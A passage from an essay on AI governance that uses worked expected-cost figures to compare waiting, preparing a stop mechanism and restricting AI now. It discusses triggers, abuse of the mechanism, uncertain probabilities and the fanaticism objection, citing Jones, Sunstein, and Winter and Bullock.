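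Someone who accepts both arguments has to say what would trigger the mechanism. One option is to use it as soon as it is ready. If the danger does not arrive first, this has a cost of 5 + 90 = 95, compared with 104 for holding it until a clear sign appears. Another option is to act on weaker signs. If disputed signs appear in 60% of the dangerous cases and 40% of the safe ones, a prepared government that acts on them has an expected cost of 88.2, even though most of its restrictions turn out to be unnecessary. This is another reason to agree on triggers in advance, although the figure leaves out the trust lost with each false alarm.

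Making the signs clearer also helps. If better testing and incident reporting raised the chance of a clear sign from 10% to 50%, a prepared government would save 25.6, but one without a stop mechanism would save only 5.6 because its late restrictions would usually fail. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends both clearer signs and better preparation. It calls for almost unlimited public spending on better information, expert staff and flexible legal powers, with hardly any burden on AI companies. The aim is for governments to be able to regulate competently if the need becomes clear, so the plan depends on that happening in time.

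The example leaves out two things that could change the ranking. The first is abuse of the stop mechanism. A 2% chance of abuse that causes a loss of 1,000 would add 20 to the cost of preparing and erase its advantage over waiting. The second is how long a restriction lasts, since its cost is fixed at 60. If the government learned that AI was safe and lifted the restriction early enough to halve that cost, restricting now would cost 63 and become the lowest-cost policy in the first row. The ranking may therefore depend as much on how easily people can lift a restriction as on how likely the danger is.

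### Objections to such sums

One objection to this comparison is that nobody knows the probabilities. The best policy in the example changes twice as the chance of danger goes from 1% to 20%, and real estimates vary much more. Ng's calculation gave one in ten million, while the 75% in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. With a range this wide, people can choose the number that supports the policy they already prefer.

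The calculation still shows what a person would have to believe to oppose preparation. On these figures, they must think that the chance of a real danger with a clear sign is below 1%, that preparation costs more than 5, or that it does not help much. People can argue about each of these claims separately.

Another approach is to choose a policy that does tolerably well whichever numbers are right. In the table, preparing and then waiting is never more than 26 worse than the best policy in the same row. Waiting without preparing is up to 71 worse, and restricting now is up to 62 worse. This favours preparation, but the table covers only five cases, and a critic of stop mechanisms could add a case in which someone abuses the mechanism.

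The opposite objection is that a loss of 1,000 is too small, because human extinction would be infinitely bad. But if the loss is infinite, the expected cost of all three policies is infinite too, because none of them always works, and the calculation can no longer rank them. People could instead choose the policy with the lowest chance of catastrophe, which in the first row is restricting now, at 3%, compared with 6.5% for preparing and 9% for waiting. That rule would require them to restrict AI whatever the drawbacks, even if doing so reduced the chance only slightly.

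Winter and Bullock doubt that the risks of AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their point is fair, though it assumes people keep control of the AI long enough to use it that way.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, keeps the loss finite by using the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head. Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The most each person should pay to remove the whole 1% risk is $100,000. A measure that might fail is worth less, and nobody knows how much any measure against AI risk would achieve.

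A related objection is that tiny chances of enormous harm can dominate the calculation. Suppose the danger has a one in a million chance of being real, and the loss is a billion instead of 1,000. The expected loss is then about 906 for waiting, 661 for preparing and 360 for restricting, so the government should restrict AI at once because of something that almost certainly won't happen. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism. Economic models can have the same problem. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who wants the best for society would give up a substantial share of everyone's consumption to avoid an extinction risk that the paper describes as almost negligible.

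The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. If a restriction also has a one in a million chance of causing a loss of a billion, perhaps by helping a dictator to take power, the expected loss from restricting now rises to about 1,360, and it becomes the worst choice. Since anyone can imagine a tiny chance of disaster from almost any policy, such chances give little guidance.

Some people would therefore ignore probabilities below some threshold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the worst dangers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest methods that reduce the risk, which would often mean preparing before restricting. Officials applying his principle would still have to decide which dangers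 are too unlikely to count.

The charge of fanaticism applies only to people whose case depends on tiny probabilities. Someone who puts the danger at 10%, the chance Fermi once gave a chain reaction, is weighing an ordinary risk, since people buy insurance against much less likely disasters. But that person needs a reason to believe the 10% estimate.
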